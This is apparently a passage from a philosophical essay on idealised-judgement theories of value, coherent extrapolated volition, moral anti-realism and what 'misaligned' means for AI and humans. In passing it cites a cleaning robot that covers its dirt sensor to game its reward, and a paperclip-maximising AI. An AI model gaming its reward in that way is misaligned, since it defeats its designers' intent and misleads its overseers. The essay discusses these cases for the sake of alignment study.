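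In the procedure Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person dwells on the facts, and her desires are rational if they survive. Nobody argues with her, rewards her or uses loaded language. For example, a man who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear by thinking often and vividly about how most dogs behave. But dwelling on facts can also remove a desire that involved no mistake. The diner who enjoyed her ant larvae could picture them squirming until she never wanted to eat them again, even if she had known all along what they were.

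An improved version of a person may also want different things for herself than the actual person should want. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 illustrate this in a 2013 article with someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up when it starts, but a version of her who knew everything would not want to. Railton's solution is to treat the informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

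We can write the common form of these theories as

X is good for A if Aᴵ would want A to want X,

where Aᴵ is A after improvement I. In Railton's example, A is the sick traveller, Aᴵ is Lonnie with full information, and X is clear fluids. Firth's theory fits only loosely, because his observer isn't an improved version of A. The others differ mainly over I, and also over whether the result settles what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, and he thought that if they wouldn't, nobody had reasons of the kind he was describing.

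### Hanna's two careers

Suppose Hanna can either join a law firm in the town where she grew up or become a geologist and spend most of each year in remote places. She knows the salaries and the hours, but not what it would be like to have lived either life for thirty years. We idealise her judgement by letting her imagine both lives in complete detail, one after the other.

If she starts with geology, she comes to love silence, and the law firm then seems crowded and petty. If she starts with law, she comes to love having three generations of the same families rely on her, and geology then seems like running away. Either way, she ends up with the same facts, and then she scores each life out of 10.

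| Life she imagines first | Geology | Law | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geology | 9 | 5 | Geology |
| Law | 4 | 7 | Law |

Under the formula, Hanna should want what her improved self would want her to want, but she has two improved selves and they disagree. If we add their scores, geology wins by 13 to 12. But the Hanna who started with law may just score more cautiously. If one of her points is equivalent to 1.5 of the other Hanna's, her 3-point preference for law becomes 4.5 points, which outweighs the other's 4-point preference for geology, and law wins.

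David Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different improved self for every moment of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that weighing the selves' preferences against each other is as hard as comparing the well-being of different people, which economists and philosophers have long argued over.

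The diner could discount her automatic disgust because she knew that she would have felt it whatever her values were. Hanna has no comparable reason to discount her love of silence or her pleasure in having people depend on her, and either could be the distortion or what she values. The diner's case therefore doesn't support a reply that a defender might make, that a properly improved Hanna would notice the effect of the order and correct for it.

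Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single viewpoint could do justice to all the lives a person might lead. Norlin's (1995) review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* contrasts choosing a life, which can change what seems good to you, with choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, which doesn't change what tastes good to you. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of resolute obtuseness would need to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either fully. Rosati thought that an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

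Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser raises difficult problems, not that one is impossible. He adds that her argument applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options. A more modest theory could ask what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. This removes the need for a superhumanly adaptable adviser, but it doesn't help Hanna, who may be able to imagine the two lives in either order.

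Sobel's own example was that nobody can compare several possible first kisses by experiencing them all, because only one can be the first. The obvious remedy is to make the adviser forget each experience before she has the next, then restore all her memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe Sobel's objection that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed in the meantime. He also objects that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone able to do so might be too different from the original person to speak for them.

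Muehlhauser and crazy88 instead suggest a parliament, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Hanna, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways, and some of them would vote and bargain over what she should do. Nobody would need to forget anything. But no member would have lived all the lives she was voting on, and somebody would have to choose the members. If most of the possible Hannas had gone mad, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". Even with sane members, one Hanna who began with geology and one who began with law would tie, and adding another who began with geology would break the tie.

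They offer the parliament's decision as a way for an AI to estimate what is good for Hanna, not as a definition of it. An estimate needn't be perfect, so this is a reasonable use for a parliament. However, an estimate has to be of something, so the theory still has to say what defines Hanna's good.

### Why charge the watch?

David Enoch, who defended moral realism against Street, raises a more basic objection in *Why idealize?* (2005). He asks why anyone who thinks that values depend on people's attitudes should want to improve those attitudes first. He compares this to checking the time on a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery, because there is a correct time and a charged watch is more likely to show it. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, charging it couldn't make it more accurate.

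Realists have a good reason to consult well-informed people, because they think such people are more likely to recognise what is valuable. The theories in question deny that anything is good for a person independently of what she would want. If a person's attitudes make things good for her, it is unclear why we shouldn't use her actual attitudes instead of idealised ones.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the theories against Enoch and reviews the other justifications that Enoch considered. One is that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch answered that this isn't enough, because we could construct many theories with plausible results. Another is that people try to imagine their options vividly before they decide. Enoch thought that they do this because they assume, perhaps without realising it, that there are values to discover. He accepted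 that his objection doesn't refute someone who openly proposes to replace the ordinary idea of value with a better one. Sobel says that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories as roughly this kind of proposal.

Sobel's main reply is that improving a person's information does help her track something independent, but that thing is what the option would be like, not its value. In a careful test of ice cream, tasters clean their palates between flavours so that one flavour doesn't affect how the next one tastes. The organisers want each taster to react to the ice cream as it really is, not to reach a favourite that they already know to be correct. Her reaction then settles which flavour she likes best.

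The same reasoning applies to larger choices. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be unhappy together. The marriage she would get is quite different from the one she wants. Sobel thinks an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, so someone who thinks that desires determine what is good for us has a reason within her own theory to prefer informed ones. He also doubts that anyone invented ideal advisers to support conclusions they already held, because it is so hard to know what an ideal adviser would want.

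I think this is a good answer to Enoch about information, but Sobel admits that it weakens if the improvement can't give a person an accurate forecast of her options. He and other philosophers had argued that nobody could have such a forecast of every life open to her. The answer also doesn't explain why we should make a person's desires more coherent, as Smith does, or bring her closer to the person she wishes she were, as Yudkowsky does, because those changes aren't ways of learning what an option is like. Dorsey, in a talk on the same dispute, likewise argues that subjectivism's central idea requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

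Sobel's reason does not settle Hanna's case. Her two improved selves still disagree, although both know what it is like to be a geologist and what it is like to be a lawyer, and so neither wants a life that she has falsely imagined.

### A brain the size of a galaxy

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that choosing among them is itself an act of valuing. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would probably require a brain the size of a galaxy. In this being's ideal world, light bounces between tiny mirrors, performing a computation that the actual Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. The being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake.

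Carlsmith would agree with this being if he went through the process that produced it. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so his later agreement doesn't show that he has learned anything. A more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statements or bad arguments. An altruist hears about its effect and has to decide whether her improved self should have read it. Whether or not she reads it, she will later think she made the right choice.

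One way to choose an improvement is to look for one that the facts alone justify. Full information is the best candidate, because a person who has it has no facts left to learn. But she may still have conflicting desires, and the facts may not settle which to give up. She might also have to decide how much a simple principle should count when it clashes with her intuitions about particular cases. A scientist can favour simple theories because they have often turned out to be true, but the theories of value in question hold that there is no independent truth about value, so simplicity can't be evidence of one.

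Another way is to use the person's own preferences about how to improve. This makes the result more clearly hers, but she may be as undecided about methods of reflection as about careers. Relying on her preferences also puts them beyond criticism, even though such preferences can be bad. For example, a man might prefer a method that fixed his present beliefs in place before he met any evidence against them. We could object that he wouldn't choose this method if he were better informed, but then we need to say which method of improvement produces the version of him whose choice counts. If we say it is the one he would choose after improvement, our answer is circular. It also isn't enough that a method produces someone who approves of it, since brainwashing can do that.

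The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has appealed to improvements in a person's judgement that she herself endorses. This would exclude most brainwashing, but she could endorse several improvements that lead to different results.

Defenders can hope that the results converge. Perhaps the order in which Hanna imagined geology and law would stop mattering if she went on to imagine a thousand other lives, talked to people who had lived them and thought for a century. Nobody knows whether it would. Defenders can also reply that a standard may be useful even if it is vague. We can recognise that some men are bald without agreeing on how many hairs a bald man may have. Carlsmith accepts that some choices, such as devoting all his resources to eating bricks, would be mistakes for him on any plausible idealisation.

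Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our possible selves as advisers and decide for ourselves how much to trust them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply refuse to follow such a self. This is reassuring in the friend's case, but a cruel man could use the same freedom to reject an idealised self who was kind. If it is never a mistake for him to do so, his idealised judgement isn't a standard for his values, even if it is a good source of advice.

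### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky's proposal deals with some of these uncertainties by giving less weight to less certain judgements. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him the empty box has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that we hardly notice we have imagined a different person.

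It is much harder to say what sort of AI Fred would want someone to build if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky describes such cases with three rough measures. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Spread is how unpredictable the outcome is. Muddle is how much his wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Hanna's volition has a lot of spread, since the order in which she imagines things could change the outcome, but each of her improved selves may be free of muddle.

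An AI following the proposal would act less readily on a volition with more distance, spread or muddle. It would also need much less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

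The AI would look for wishes that many people's volitions share, which is why Yudkowsky calls the target "coherent". A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might not outweigh a strong and clear one held by 10%, so he isn't proposing a simple majority vote. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. Dearnaley instead proposes using evolutionary psychology to find what people share.

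One commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's article explains why this approach appeals to programmers. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but it could in principle compute which moves lead to a win. Similarly, an AI could model how a person makes decisions, replace her false beliefs with true ones in the model and run it again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the corrected model will choose water.

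Idealising a person's judgement works if the AI can separate what she values from what she believes. Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal is written in one part of its program. We could give the robot any amount of knowledge without changing its goal, but we could also find out what it valued by reading the program, so there would be no need to idealise it. He thinks human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are too entangled to separate in this way.

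Yudkowsky's story about Fred shows the kind of conflict the AI would have to resolve. Fred plans to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would reject the killing if his hatred faded. Almost everyone would prefer this result. But the hatred and the wish to be free of it both belong to Fred, so if we ask only what he values, we need a reason to let the wish override the hatred. Carlsmith raises this problem for any theory that gives priority to people's desires about their desires.

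Yudkowsky answers that the AI should also work out people's volitions in the way they would wish it to, which is circular in the way Carlsmith describes. Yudkowsky called his measures ad hoc and expected to replace them, and a cautious AI could still avoid many disasters by using them. But caution wouldn't help the AI determine which of Hanna's improved selves was right.

### Would she take the advice?

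A person's idealised judgement has a much better claim to authority over her than her fitness does. If she learns that she would abandon her plans once she understood them better, she has a reason to reconsider them, because she wants her plans to be good, not just to seem good. Railton required that a person's good not be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel thinks that informed desires meet this requirement. We don't find it sinister, for example, that asking local people which restaurants are good might change what we want to eat.

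Some improved selves would be harder to accept. Rosati pointed out that an adviser may need feelings that the actual person lacks. Suppose a blunt woman hurts her friends by listing their faults. To appreciate how much she hurts them, her adviser would have to empathise with them, and might then want things she doesn't care about. As Norlin puts the objection, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

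Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be partly motivate her. The blunt woman already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser if she would like to be kinder herself. But if she has no such wish, and nothing else she cares about favours the advice, it is hard to see why she should follow it just because it comes from a version of herself.

The adviser might also know so much more than she does that the two have little in common. Sobel suggested that an ideally informed self might see an ordinary human life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead. An ordinary woman who ignored this advice wouldn't obviously be making a mistake. The less a person has in common with her adviser, the weaker her reason to defer to it, even if it knows more.

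Independence is also a matter of degree. A person's idealised judgement can contradict a particular desire she has today, but it depends on her values more than the designer's wish for a clean room depended on the reward function. If Hanna had started with very different values, her idealised judgement would probably have been different too. A man who loved cruelty might still love it after learning all the facts and making his desires consistent. His idealised judgement then couldn't count against his cruelty. A moral realist would say he was still wrong, but these theories give no grounds for saying so.

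Idealised judgement gives a clear answer in some cases and none in others. Both of Hanna's improved selves might reject a third job, selling worthless insurance to pensioners, in which case she would be making a mistake if she took it. There may be no answer between geology and law, because her improved selves disagree. An incomplete standard can still be a standard, as the designer's intention was, but Hanna needed help choosing between geology and law.

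Hanna's idealised judgement also differs from the designer's intention because it is hypothetical. The designer had her intention before the robot existed, and she wrote the reward function to express it. No fully informed Hanna ever tried to express her wishes in the actual Hanna's values, so those values can't be a failed attempt to carry out a fully informed Hanna's instructions. The actual Hanna may sometimes aim at such a judgement, for instance when she asks whether she will regret her decision, but she is then trying to work out what she would think, not what somebody already thinks.

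A defender could point out that designers' intentions are partly hypothetical too, as with the vase that the designer had never thought about. But her existing desires settled that case, and Fred is in the same position. If we tell him where the diamond is, he will ask for box B because he already wants the diamond. Before Hanna could answer, she would have to become either someone who loved silence or someone who loved having people depend on her, and nothing she wants now settles which.

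## What remains if no standard lies outside our values?

Hanna, torn between geology and law, may be looking for an answer that doesn't exist. Some philosophers think everyone is in her position when it comes to what they care about most, because nothing outside people's own values could show those values to be right or wrong. These philosophers disagree about how much this changes.

### The paper-knife

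In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) gives the example of a paper-knife. Its maker knew what it was for before making it, so its "essence" came before its existence. People who believe in a creator think of human beings in the same way. Sartre didn't believe in one, so he concluded that there is no human nature, because "there is no God to have a conception of ...", and that people exist first and define themselves afterwards.

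If there is no creator, then no creator made us for a purpose, but we could still have a nature. Wolves hunt in packs whether or not anyone thought of wolves beforehand, and Foot's standard for human beings, which she drew from the way they live, doesn't need a creator either. Sartre also criticised French professors of the 1880s who gave up God but hoped to keep honesty and other values as they were. He thought nothing could be good in advance of human choices without a perfect mind to think it. But few people believe that 17 would stop being prime if no God thought about it, and a moral realist can say that cruelty would likewise still be wrong.

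Sartre had another argument that doesn't depend on atheism. During the war, a pupil asked him whether to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother. The pupil's elder brother had died in 1940, and his mother now lived only for him. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left he might help a whole nation or spend the war filling in forms. As a Christian he would have to love his neighbour, but the doctrine didn't specify whether that meant his mother or the soldiers. He could ask a priest, but some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so in choosing a priest he would largely be choosing the advice. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

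The pupil had to decide for himself, but so does a juror, and the defendant may be guilty whatever she decides. The pupil's case is persuasive because it is hard to think of anything he could learn that would make one of his choices a mistake. It would be much less persuasive if he had been wondering whether to inform on his neighbours for money.

Sartre accepted Dostoevsky's remark that everything is permitted if God doesn't exist, but he still thought people could go wrong. He compared moral choice to painting. Nobody can say in advance what an artist ought to paint, but the picture can still be coherent or incoherent. He also thought that people who blame their conduct on their passions, or claim their values were forced on them, are deceiving themselves about their freedom.

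He went further and argued that anyone who sees that values depend on free choice must want freedom for everybody, since each person's freedom depends on other people's. This step is weak, because a slave-owner gains some of his freedom at the expense of the people he owns. The slave-owner could openly admit that he had chosen his values and go on choosing them.

### Mackie's error theory

The philosopher J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by stating that there are no objective values. He thought that people who call cruelty wrong mean that everyone has a reason not to be cruel, whatever they want, and not just that they themselves dislike cruelty or that their society forbids it. Mackie believed that nothing gives people reasons regardless of what they want, and that all such claims are therefore false. Philosophers call this view an error theory. An error theorist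 thinks of moral claims much as an atheist thinks of claims about God's wishes, as sincere and intelligible but untrue.

One of Mackie's arguments starts from moral disagreement. Scientists usually disagree because their evidence is incomplete, whereas moral disagreements seem to reflect different ways of life. Mackie thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. A realist can reply that people share a few basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie answered that many moral judgements are immediate reactions, which people don't derive from principles.

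Mackie also argued that objective values would be very strange. Just knowing about one would have to show a person what to do and make her want to do it, and she would need a special faculty to detect it. Critics reply that the same argument would rule out reasons for belief, since good evidence seems to give people a reason to believe something whether they want to or not. If nothing has that sort of authority, then nobody ought to believe Mackie's conclusion, however good his argument is. An error theorist can accept this, because an argument can be sound even if nobody ought to believe its conclusion, but many people will find that harder to accept than objective values.

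Mackie accepted that a judgment can be true or false by an agreed standard. For example, once the organisers of a sheepdog trial have decided what they are looking for, it is true or false that one dog did better than another. He could therefore agree that a robot that covers its dirt sensor fails by its designer's standard. He would deny only that this standard gives a reason to anyone who doesn't care about the designer's aims.

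Mackie's view doesn't license cruelty either. If "permitted" means that some authority allows an act, then an error theorist should reject "everything is permitted" along with "cruelty is forbidden". Mackie spent much of his book discussing what morality people should invent, and he thought morality's main purpose was to make up for people's limited sympathy for one another.

### Caligula's reasons

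Street, who used evolution to argue against moral realism, thinks value judgements can be true without any authority beyond the people who make them. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes the definition from her 2008 paper "Constructivism about Reasons". In simpler words,

Something is a reason for a person to act in a certain way if and only if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

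Suppose a woman believes her brother insulted her and thinks this gives her a reason to avoid him. She also thinks that a misunderstanding is no reason to avoid anyone, and she then learns that he was talking about somebody else. Her judgement doesn't hold up given this fact, so she never had the reason she thought she had. We can reach this conclusion by working out what her present values imply given the facts, without imagining an improved version of her with different feelings.

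Philosophers call such views constructivist. *Constructivism in Metaethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers disagree about which views count as realist and which as anti-realist, so the label doesn't tell us much about where Street stands. Her view of someone whose values are both consistent and horrible would tell us more.

The standard example is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts, and values nothing that counts against doing so. On Street's account, as Guardo points out, he has conclusive reason to torture people. Christine Korsgaard had tried to avoid this result by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity, including other people's. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street replied that being a creature with values doesn't commit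 anyone to particular ones, and that a person's reasons depend on the values she happens to start with.

Street's view is easier to accept if we remember how unusual this Caligula is. The historical emperor presumably also wanted to be safe and admired, and his cruelty helped get him murdered. A man whose cruelty conflicted with nothing else he wanted would be more like an alien. We would also have excellent reasons, based on our own values, to lock him up.

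The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought we should accept realism even if nobody could answer Street's evolutionary argument, because only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. He wanted to be able to say that Caligula is mistaken, which Street's view doesn't allow. Realism still wouldn't make Caligula any less dangerous, since he might know the moral truth and not care.

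*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adds that Street's view gives people too few reasons. A passer-by whose values are coherent but who cares nothing for strangers would have no reason to save a drowning child. The paper's main objection concerns people whose judgements conflict. Suppose Sartre's pupil judges that his mother's grief is a reason to stay, but also that private grief is no reason for anything while France is occupied. Suppose he has an equally firm pair of judgements about going to England. If each judgement defeats the one it conflicts with, he has no reason to stay or to go. That seems wrong, since he plainly has some reason to do each. Street could answer that the more deeply held judgement in each pair survives, but this doesn't help if he holds both equally deeply.

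### How love began

Yudkowsky also thinks there is nothing beyond our values to appeal to, but he doesn't think this should trouble us. In *Created Already in Motion* (2008), he discusses a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a third premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs another premise linking A, B and C to Z, and so on without end.

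Yudkowsky thinks the tortoise lacks a tendency to draw conclusions, which no further premise can supply. He thinks the same is true of values. A mind could believe that pulling a toddler off a railway track is "fuzzle", a word he made up, but it would do nothing unless it already tended to do whatever it believed was fuzzle. No argument could therefore give values to a mind that had none, and our inability to justify kindness to a rock doesn't show that kindness is flawed.

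This shows that everyone, including Caligula, has to start somewhere, but not that we have started in the right place. Yudkowsky addresses this worry in another essay from 2008, *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue about how natural selection could have produced love. One speaker marvels that a process which lets elephants starve when their teeth wear out has made creatures capable of mercy. The other answers that this is no coincidence, because selection also gave people the values by which they judge the result wonderful. It would be an extraordinary coincidence only if the result also met some standard outside humanity.

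The second speaker adds that love had to come from something that didn't love, just as life had to come from something that wasn't alive. Otherwise neither could have begun. If so, coming from a mindless process can't count against human values in particular, because the first values anywhere must have come from one.

Whether an attitude's origin discredits it depends on whether the attitude is supposed to match something outside the person who holds it. Suppose a farmer loves rain because it meant a day off when he was a boy. Learning this gives him no reason to love it less. But if an aching knee makes him believe it will rain tomorrow, he should check the forecast, since his knee may be a poor guide to the weather. Realists think values are like the farmer's belief, and Yudkowsky thinks they are more like his love of rain.

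However, if selection also made people ready to hate outsiders, the same argument implies that this origin doesn't discredit hatred either. Yudkowsky accepts that there are "no universally compelling arguments" for beauty and altruism. People who prefer love to hatred can give reasons, but only by appealing to other things they value.

### Sandcastles

In *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), Carlsmith examines deep atheism, the outlook behind these essays. He calls the belief that no good God made the world "shallow atheism". Deep atheism extends the same distrust to nature, to intelligence and to the institutions and people one grew up relying on. If a perfect God made everything, we could expect whatever exists to be good in some way, even if we couldn't see how. Without God, we can't assume that what exists ought to exist, so we need evidence that any particular thing is good.

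How much we should expect from an indifferent universe depends on how particular our values are, so Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the world is probably bad. He imagines shaking a box of sand. If only sandcastles are good, the result will almost certainly be just sand, which is neither good nor terrible. But if only the absence of suffering matters, a box of sand is already fine. Yudkowsky's values are very particular, so he expects little from any process that people don't steer.

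Deep atheists also don't expect intelligence to supply good values, because reasoning can test a value only against the facts and other values, as Street also argued. Carlsmith points out that realists who think reason puts people in touch with moral truth should predict that intelligent aliens and AI systems will come to agree with us about morality, as they presumably would about arithmetic. Yudkowsky predicts that they won't. In one of his stories, humans meet aliens who eat their own children and still approve of it after reflection. If he is right, an AI system built to make paperclips wouldn't become kind by reasoning, and its designers would have to give it better aims.

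Some realists avoid the prediction by saying that aliens might know the moral truth without caring about it. Their view would then give us much less reason to feel safe among intelligent strangers.

Carlsmith also notes that theists and realists sometimes defend their views by saying that life would otherwise be meaningless, which is no evidence that they are right. Dworkin's argument is better, since he was saying that it seems clearly false that Caligula had reason to torture people, not that it would be dreadful if he did. Still, selection and upbringing could have made this seem false whether or not realism is correct.

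On this view, goodness comes from what Carlsmith calls our hearts. Nature was indifferent, but it happened to produce creatures who care about pleasure, love and friendship. Unsurprisingly, such things are within our reach, because our ancestors came to value things in their surroundings. Carlsmith is describing this view more than defending it. He says his deepest moral experiences feel like perceiving something that was already there, and he thinks realism captures this better.

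### A bar in Paris

The cleaning robot's reward function could be wrong because its designer intended something else. But intentions can be wrong too. Suppose the designer works for a hospital and wants the floors polished to protect patients from infection, but the polish harbours bacteria. Her intention then fails to serve something she values, the patients' health. We can also ask what makes it right to value their health. The answers must go on for ever, come back to something we have already mentioned, or stop.

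One might argue that a chain of standards must end in something with authority of its own. A clerk can issue a valid permit because a manager authorised him to, and the manager could authorise him because a minister appointed her. If the minister was an impostor, the permit was never valid. If authority always passes down in this way, and nothing gives the designer's deepest values any authority, then they gave none to her intention, and covering the sensor was not a mistake.

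But some standards have nothing behind them. In the 1790s, French scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and made a platinum bar meant to be that length. Later measurements showed the bar was about 0.2 mm too short. When several countries agreed to make a new standard bar, they copied the old one instead of correcting it to match the Earth. The new bar defined the metre from 1889 to 1960, so a ruler was wrong if it differed from the bar, but nobody could sensibly say the bar was the wrong length for a metre.

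The designer's intention can likewise set the standard for the robot. If the floor stays dirty, her attempt to clean it has failed, even if she had no further reason for wanting it clean, or had a bad reason, like the burglar with his lock-picking robot. A permit is different because it is supposed to bind other people, who can reasonably ask what gives it that authority. The argument from the impostor rests on a confusion between whether an attempt succeeded and whether its aim was worth having.

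The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in doing it. Suppose he builds a robot to help him, and it turns on televisions instead. This defeats his intention, but it is hard to see why that matters, even to him. We usually care when an attempt fails because we assume its aim had some point. Someone who wants an authoritative end to the series could say that this assumption needs support.

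Human values can support one another without a standard outside them. The hospital designer has seen patients suffer and would be ashamed to have made them worse. Her aim fits with much else that she cares about, whereas the man with the radios has only an urge. A further standard might not help anyway, because we could ask what supports it too, as Nozick pointed out about larger purposes.

The history of the metre also suggests why the series might stop at values. People could say the old bar was too short only while they were using it to match the Earth. The reward function was an attempt to capture the designer's intention, which was itself an attempt to protect her patients. If her concern for them isn't an attempt to match anything further, it can't fail in the way her reward function did. Realists would reply that her concern is an attempt to respond to what really matters, and that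 she would say so herself. Mackie would agree that she would say this, but he would think she was wrong.

### Three landlords

Even if the series stops at people's values, we can still criticise many of them. Suppose, for example, that three landlords refuse to let flats to foreigners. The first believes foreigners damage flats, but his own records show they don't. The second thinks a landlord should judge each applicant individually, yet makes an exception for foreigners that he can't defend. The third knows all the facts and simply dislikes foreigners, and nothing else he values counts against refusing them.

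| | First landlord | Second landlord | Third landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackie | Wrong about the flats | Defeats one of his own aims | Makes no mistake |
| Street | Lacks the reason he thinks he has | Wrong about what his own values imply | Makes no mistake and has reason to refuse |
| Yudkowsky | Wrong about the flats | Inconsistent | Acts wrongly, though perhaps no argument could move him |

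Yudkowsky's last verdict differs because of how he uses the word "wrong". In other essays from 2008, he uses it to refer to the values that humans broadly share, not the values of the person acting. He can therefore call the third landlord's conduct wrong without claiming that the landlord has any reason to care. Sartre could add that any of the three who says he has no choice is deceiving himself.

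Real people usually resemble the first two landlords more than the third. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery partly by claiming that some people lack the ability to deliberate and are better off under a master. That was false of the people the Greeks enslaved, so we can fault his defence without appealing to anything outside his values. Street also points out that human beings share much of their nature, which gives us some reason to hope that few people's values are as consistently hostile as the third landlord's.

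If nearly everyone shared his hostility, neither Mackie nor Street could say that they were all mistaken. A dissenter could still look for something else they cared about that counted against it, such as the happiness of a daughter who wanted to marry a foreigner. If the dissenter found nothing, she could oppose them but couldn't show them that they were mistaken.

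## What can it mean to call humans misaligned?

The dissenter among the hostile landlords might call everyone around her misaligned, and some people who work on AI safety say something similar about our whole species. But "humans are misaligned" is neither true nor false until we say what humans are misaligned with, just as "Leeds is north" is neither true nor false until we say what Leeds is north of.

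Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of mistake in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) with old magazine covers of a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that the monster would find her attractive, though it would presumably prefer other monsters. They treated attractiveness as a function of the woman alone, when it also depends on the admirer.

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment as a relation between an AI, A, and an operator, H. A is aligned with H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned, because it was trying to please H and was only wrong about H's preference. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave an example of misalignment in which an AI wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

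This definition concerns what A is trying to do, so good results are neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. A couple who have nine children because they enjoy a large family have very high fitness, but they aren't trying to increase it. A devout woman who does her best to follow her creator's wishes but misreads them is aligned with her creator, even if everything she does is unwelcome.

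In *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes defines an AI as aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those were. By this definition, if the designers were maniacs who wanted the AI to kill everyone, an AI that tried to do so would be aligned.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives several other definitions. Leonard Dung's also refers to what the designers want, and Carlsmith's refers to "unintended behavior" that comes from problems with an AI's objectives. Neither could apply to humans unless somebody had intended something for us. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". A poisoner's goals fit this definition, because nearly everyone else finds them undesirable. If we apply it to all of humanity, we seem to mean that what humans want is undesirable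 from a human perspective, which needs explaining.

"A human perspective" also leaves open which humans. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should always ask for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. An AI might perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, but still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix borrows his framework from economics, where one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may have different aims. Humans are often misaligned in this sense. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may recommend one that her patient doesn't need. We can call the surgeon misaligned without a theory of value, because we are comparing her aims with her patient's wishes.

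But nobody delegated a task to humanity, unless a creator did. If someone says that humans are misaligned with evolution, we can agree only that humans may be selection-misaligned, because evolution has no goals. If they mean that our values are wrong in some further way, they need to say what those values fail to match.

### Wei Dai's question

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the issue in a series of forum posts in 2018. Software that recognises images often fails on pictures unlike the ones it learned from, and someone who knows its weaknesses can design a picture to fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He had come to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. Previously, he had thought that people have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases.

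He worried that even an AI that sincerely wanted to help people could push them out of that region. It might give them power faster than their moral ideas could develop, or invent pleasures that some part of them couldn't resist. By trying to find out what people liked best, it might in effect be searching for whatever their values overrated.

One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off? Would it matter if she saved the game first but never meant to resume it, or if identical creatures were living in another copy? Nothing like this existed while human instincts were developing. Dai pointed out that always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer, because it may waste resources that could do more good.

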